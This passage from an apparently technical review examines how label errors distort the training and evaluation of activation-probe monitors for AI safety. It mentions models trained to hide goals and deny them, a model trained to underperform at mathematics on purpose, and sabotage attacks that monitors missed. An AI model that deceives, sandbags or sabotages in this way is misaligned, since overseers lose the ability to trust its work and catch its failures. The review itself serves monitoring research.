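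Tied scores can have the same effect. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol read the agents' transcripts and scored each step for suspicion. Its AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.957, but it had no usable threshold at a false-positive rate of 1% because at least 4.6% of the negative steps had the maximum score. Some of those steps had that score because the provider had blocked the request, which the researchers counted as maximum suspicion.

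### Errors that training and test labels share

Random errors in test labels usually make a monitor look worse than it is. Systematic errors can make it look better if the probe has learned the same errors from its training labels.

The earlier vocabulary example, in which the labeller marks some harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary as harmful, can show this exactly. The table compares a monitor that scores only harm with one that weights harm and vocabulary equally. A probe becomes the second monitor if the labeller marks every harmless text with sensitive vocabulary in the probe's training data as harmful.

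| Harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary recorded as harmful in the test set | Measured AUROC, harm alone | Measured AUROC, harm and vocabulary equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| 40% | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| 60% | 0.885 | 0.912 |
| 100% | 0.833 | 1.000 |

The first row gives the true AUROCs, since all its labels are correct. As the labeller makes more mistakes, the better monitor's measured AUROC falls and the worse monitor's rises. They cross when half of these texts have wrong labels. In the last row, the worse monitor can reach perfect recall with a measured false-positive rate of zero, although it flags half of all harmless texts.

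In 2016, Menon and colleagues proved that for a broad class of label errors that depend on content, the best ranking by recorded labels is also the best by true labels. In the 60% row, for example, a monitor that gives harm twice the weight of vocabulary would rank perfectly by true labels, and its measured AUROC would be 0.967, higher than that of either monitor in the table. But developers usually choose among a few imperfect monitors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best of these will have the highest measured AUROC.

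Training and test data often share a labeller. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the transcripts for both and also wrote extra training dialogues. It had to support each verdict with exact quotations from the record, which should reduce invented evidence. It also voted three times on each transcript, which doesn't correct consistent mistakes. The procedure marks doubtful verdicts for human review, but a person may not have reviewed them.

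An independent labeller can expose shared errors if it doesn't have the same bias. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect false answers about politically sensitive topics from models developed in China. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge because one from the same family of models might have accepted the false answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's labels could still contain other errors.

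### Tests that avoid disputed labels

Researchers lack confidently labelled examples of strategic deception, so Hollinsworth and colleagues test for statements that the model believes are false, which is a narrower target. In one test, they ask each multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and keep it only if the model always chooses the same answer. Then they add a hint that cites an answer key and points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they label the response deceptive. A program compares the letters, so the label doesn't depend on a judge.

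An answer key is evidence, so the model might have sincerely changed its mind. A follow-up question reduces this problem. The researchers ask the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, insert "yes" or "no" as its reply, and compare the probe's scores for the two replies. The "yes" is false even if the key persuaded the model.

This construction removes questions on which the model wavers, so the test can't measure how a probe handles half-held beliefs. Between 197 and 601 questions per model remained. Even on these clear cases, averages of linear probes without access to a model's written reasoning flagged at most 42% of any model's lies, at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest examples from the training distribution.

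For the political questions, the judge scored each answer for deceptiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers counted answers above 90 as deceptive and answers below 10 as honest, and left out the rest. This removed 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including those that mostly repeat the Chinese government's position with some acknowledgement that others dispute it. On the remaining answers, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all models except the smallest.

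A simple model shows how much such a filter can improve the result. Suppose deceptiveness is spread evenly from 0 to 100, answers above 50 count as deceptive, and a monitor's score equals the deceptiveness plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. Across all answers, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.92 and catches 40% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. On only the answers with deceptiveness above 90 or below 10, its AUROC is 0.999 and it catches 98% at the same false-positive rate.

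Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They kept a lie only if the model's written reasoning revealed the goal to another monitor. One model was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, and the probe's AUROC for its denials was only 0.63. Either the probe failed or the labels were wrong because the model didn't believe it had the goal. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. But the example may also have made the lie easier to detect, because the denial then contradicted the conversation, and the probes had trained mainly on such contradictions.

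The researchers left 11 scenarios of the benchmark SHADE-Arena out of the sabotage tests because the steps of the side task were difficult to label one at a time. They also left out attacks in which the judge had recognised no side-task step. In a scenario about allocating money to charities, this removed 20 successful attacks by Kimi K3, an open model. These attacks count as neither caught nor missed, although a deployed monitor would have had to deal with them.

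A developer can instead keep the disputed texts and report a range. Suppose a monitor flags five of 1,000 clearly harmless texts and 30 of 100 disputed ones. If the 30 are all harmful and the other 70 harmless, the false-positive rate is 0.5%. If the 30 are all harmless and the other 70 harmful, the rate is 3.4%. Having a specialist label those 100 texts would be more useful than adding another thousand easy ones.

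## Choosing between more labels, cleaner labels and discarded labels

A specialist who labels disputed texts costs money that could buy many more labels from a judge. Suppose a checked label costs $1 and is always right, while a cheap one costs $0.10 and is wrong 20% of the time, at random. A budget of $1,000 buys 1,000 checked labels or 10,000 cheap ones. For a probe that averages out label errors, it takes $1/(1-2r)^2$ noisy labels to replace one correct label, which is 2.8 at this error rate. The cheap labels are therefore worth about 3,600 correct ones. They are the better purchase whenever

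$$\frac{\text{price of a checked label}}{\text{price of a cheap label}}>\frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}.$$

If checked labels cost ten times as much, cheap ones win up to an error rate of 34%.

For the same reason, when there are plenty of unlabelled texts, it is better to pay for one label on each of several training texts than for several labels on the same text. With 20% random errors, the majority vote of three labellers is wrong 10.4% of the time, which makes the vote worth 0.63 of a correct label. Three labels spread over three texts are worth 1.08 correct labels in total. Voting makes more sense for test sets, and for rare positives when there are no further examples to label.

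### When the cheap labels share a bias

The comparison changes if the cheap labels come from the labeller in the earlier vocabulary example, who marks 40% of harmless texts that contain sensitive vocabulary as harmful. The table shows recall for a mean-difference probe with 3,584 entries, nearly all unrelated to harm or vocabulary. Every entry has a random spread of 0.5, and the developer uses correctly labelled texts to set a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts. Both kinds of cheap label are wrong 10% of the time.

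| Budget | Checked labels | Cheap labels, random errors | Cheap labels, vocabulary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 37% | 84% | 76% |
| $1,000 | 72% | 92% | 84% |
| $3,000 | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| $10,000 | 93% | 95% | 88% |

Cheap labels with random errors are a better purchase than checked labels at every budget. Cheap labels with vocabulary errors are better at $300 and $1,000, when chance variation in a small sample does more harm than the labeller's bias. The two are equally good at about $3,000, and beyond that recall with the cheap labels stays at or below 88%, however many the developer buys. Checked labels would catch up at a smaller budget if the activations had fewer irrelevant entries, because fewer checked labels would then be needed to train a good probe.

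Research on satellite and aerial images supports the view that an error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful labels are. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) corrupted the outlines in image labels in four ways, each adjusted to the same overall label quality. Shifting the outlines randomly did the least damage on all nine datasets they compared. They also trained on real imperfect labels for five datasets, and on four of these the real errors did more damage than the closest simulated ones.

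### Buying some of each

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested buying a mix of cheap and correct labels for yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging grammar and answering science questions. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, produced the cheap labels. They trained a stronger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. Cheap labels again cost $0.10 and correct ones $1, in an imaginary currency.

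Averaged over five tasks, the best use of up to $64 was to buy only cheap labels. Between $256 and $512, a mixture was best, and from $1,024 it was best to buy only correct labels. Mallen and Belrose's explanation is that cheap labels move the model in the right direction at first, but once it has learned most of what they can teach, the next dollar is better spent on correct ones. They also give figures for three tasks, where a few cheap labels were still useful at the third budget:

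| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, cheap labels made up nine in ten of the labels but only about half of the spending. Buying correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at this budget, but made no difference at $1,025.

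Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten. These results may not carry over to probes, because Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned whole models. They also say their benchmarks aren't reliable enough to compare methods above 99% accuracy, which is where a monitor with a low false-positive rate has to operate. Their budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels they used to train the cheap labeller on each task.

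Results with newer models are similar, and they also show that discarding most of a weak model's labels can help. *Trust Functions* describes a small network that uses a weak model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. The researchers trained stronger models on only the answers with the highest predicted reliability. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Every row except the first uses the same number of training labels.

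| Training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| weak labels on which two weak models agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| weak labels that the network trusts most | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement between two weak models was a much poorer filter, and for Qwen3-14B it was worse than no filter. The network learned from correct labels on a different test in the same format, and *Trust Functions* reports that it worked less well when the format changed. To use it, a developer would need a correctly labelled dataset close to the monitor's task.

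One way to get more labels is to train a probe on a few correct ones and use it to label the rest of the data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes this method for data on which of two responses people prefer. A linear probe trained on 500 labels for the small model Qwen 3 0.6B was between 57.7% and 75.3% accurate on three datasets. If its errors were random, it would take about 42 labels of 57.7% accuracy to replace one correct label. But the probe computes its labels from the activations, so its errors aren't random, and a monitoring probe trained on the same activations could fit those labels perfectly by learning to make the same mistakes.

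For safety probes, the closest test of buying many cheap labels and a few careful ones is an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues. They first trained probes for high-stakes conversations on synthetic data, then continued training on examples from the datasets used for testing. As few as 32 of these examples improved the probes significantly. Probes trained on both kinds of data beat those trained only on the test-dataset examples, even when there were 256 of them. GPT-4o labelled both kinds, so the added examples had more relevant text but not better labels. A developer with money for a few hundred careful labels should probably spend it on labelling real traffic.

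### A few positives and thousands of negatives

Serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a developer has only a handful of verified examples but plenty of ordinary traffic. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether it is better to train on all the negative examples or only as many as there are positive ones. They used up to 1,750 negatives to train probes that detect spam e-mails, and up to 340 for probes that detect dishonest answers in MASK.

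With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were only 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on MASK.

The formula for a mean difference shows why extra negatives help and why the help is limited. Its random error has a variance proportional to

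$$\frac1{n_+}+\frac1{n_-}.$$

The variance term is 0.4 with five examples of each class. With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is about 0.2, the same as with ten of each. Even unlimited negatives therefore reduce the variance no more than doubling a balanced training set would. With 50 or more positives, adding many more negatives still halves the variance, but there is less error left to remove.

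The advantage did not clearly carry over to a different source of data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, using all the negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points with one to ten positives and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150, perhaps because the probes had learned in more detail what ordinary e-mail looks like, which helps little with text messages.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with these messages raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real positives did. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse on average, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated messages were very similar to each other, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Performance fell most for probes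 that compare a text with the average of each class, which are closely related to the mean-difference probe. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features kept improving.

### Unrecognised positives among the negatives

Nobody can read thousands of negatives carefully, so some of them may be positives that the labeller missed. If this were true of 1% of the 1,750 e-mails, there would be about 18 missed positives and at most ten verified ones. The missed ones would still carry little weight, because Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the two classes equal total weight in their linear probes. Each of ten verified positives then counts as much as 175 negatives, and all 18 missed ones together count about a tenth as much as one verified positive. If the misses are random, the difference between the class means shrinks by only 1%. A probe with a weak penalty could still fit the missed positives individually.

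Setting the threshold on these negatives is a bigger worry, because the missed positives among them limit recall, just as mislabelled positives in a test set do.

Missed positives are also unlikely to resemble the verified ones. If reviewers catch only clumsy lies, the training set contains no skilful lies labelled as lies, and every skilful lie that the probe flags counts as a false alarm when the developer sets the threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this. Their data made such a difference somewhat less likely, because they kept only e-mails that the model classified correctly when asked directly. A developer could test the effect with little effort by relabelling some verified positives of one kind as negatives and retraining the probe.

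### Throwing out the doubtful cases

A developer can delete examples with doubtful labels instead of paying to resolve them. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, dropped messages with middling stakes or low confidence. Deleted examples are easy to replace if texts are plentiful, but a filter for doubtful examples may miss the ones that people find doubtful.

In *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests methods for evaluating AI agents, judges filtered pairs of examples, and three people rated their confidence in their own labels from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). Filtering raised agreement on the labels, but mean confidence changed by only 0.02. The confidence ratings were more informative, as agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three people felt certain and 0.270 on the other 109.

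A strict filter can work if its designers accept losing some good examples. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a filter that removes ambiguous questions. An author checked it by labelling 800 questions by hand. The filter caught most of the ambiguous questions but also discarded some clear ones. Of 100 new question pairs that it would have kept, two were still ambiguous.

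Discarding texts is harmless only if they are like the ones kept, and for a monitor they usually won't be. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), on detecting hateful memes, gives examples that a model classified with low confidence. They include a harmless meme with misleading sensitive words and a hateful one that makes sense only with background knowledge. The paper's method trains on such cases because they show where the boundary between hateful and harmless memes lies.

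Deleting suspect labels can bias a probe, as the vocabulary example shows. If the developer keeps all the labels, the mean difference tilts 14 degrees towards vocabulary, as before. Suppose a filter removes all harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary because the judge was unsure about them. The remaining labels are all correct, but the tilt grows to 27 degrees because sensitive vocabulary now occurs only in harmful texts. Even a perfect filter that deletes only the wrong labels leaves a tilt of 7 degrees, while correcting those labels removes the tilt.

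Logistic regression is less sensitive to deletions, because it models the label given the text rather than how common each kind of text is. In this example, where the harm entry is exactly 1 or −1, all the labels left after either filter are correct, so logistic regression would find the right direction given a weak penalty and enough data. If the developer keeps the wrong labels, logistic regression learns the labeller's bias. A developer using either method should still check a sample of the texts the filter flags before deleting them.

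### Keeping the doubt in the label

Instead of deleting a disputed text, developers can record how disputed it is. If three of five annotators call a text harmful, the label can be 0.6, which omits only who cast which vote. The logistic loss is linear in the label, so training on 0.6 is the same as training on the five votes separately, three with label 1 and two with label 0.

Rounding the label to 1 discards information. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (2025) describes two photographs that people rated 3.38 and 3.49 out of 5. A cut at 3.4 puts them in different classes, "fair" and "good", though their quality is almost the same. Assigning each rating to a single class distorted it 10 to 35 times as much as spreading the label over neighbouring classes.

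Graded labels suit real disagreement among annotators. They are less suitable for slips, because a vote share preserves errors that a majority vote would mostly remove. They don't remove a shared bias either. If 40% of annotators wrongly flag harmless texts that contain sensitive vocabulary, the average label on those texts is 0.4, and a logistic-regression probe learns the same thing as it did from the single biased labeller. In the only evidence from a safety monitor, Cunningham and colleagues found that soft labels did about as well as hard ones. A classifier produced those soft labels, so the result is weak evidence about the votes of people who disagree.

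### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in what a developer has to know before using them. Few have had a direct test on a safety probe.

| Remedy | What the developer needs first | Evidence from safety probes |
|---|---|---|
| More cheap labels | a rough error rate, and reason to think the errors are random | Wu and Wei varied the number of labels, but not the error rate |
| Checked labels | a trusted labeller | no known comparison at equal cost |
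| Corrected loss | both flip rates | no known test |
| Tuned weight penalty | a validation set with correct labels | no known test with deliberate label errors; Wang and Zhang used images |
| Examples from deployment | real traffic, labelled by the monitor's own definition | McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 helped |
| Few positives, all the negatives | verified positives, and an estimate of how many the negatives hide | Tyagi and Heimersheim found gains on honesty |
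| Generated positives | some real positives, and a check that the new ones vary | Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this only on spam |
| Discarding doubtful cases | confidence scores, and a look at what the filter removes | McKenzie and colleagues used it for training and test data |
| Graded labels | several votes per text, or a judge with reliable confidence scores | Cunningham and colleagues found little difference |

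Several rows require correct labels, but a developer who uses them only to choose between cheap sources may not need many. Li and Cai analyse how to weight the labels of $m$ labellers when training one linear classifier. The extra error from choosing these weights with $n$ correct labels is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$. With five judges, the developer has only four unknowns to estimate, even if the probe has 3,584 parameters. Li and Cai also prove, under stronger assumptions, that combining cheap labels with a few correct ones can beat every method that uses the correct ones alone. This advantage disappears as correct labels become plentiful, unless the best mixture of cheap labels is already nearly perfect. They tested the theory only on synthetic data.

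A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of text. A developer who already suspects that a judge mislabels requests written in cipher should therefore pay to have some of those requests labelled, whatever the random sample shows.
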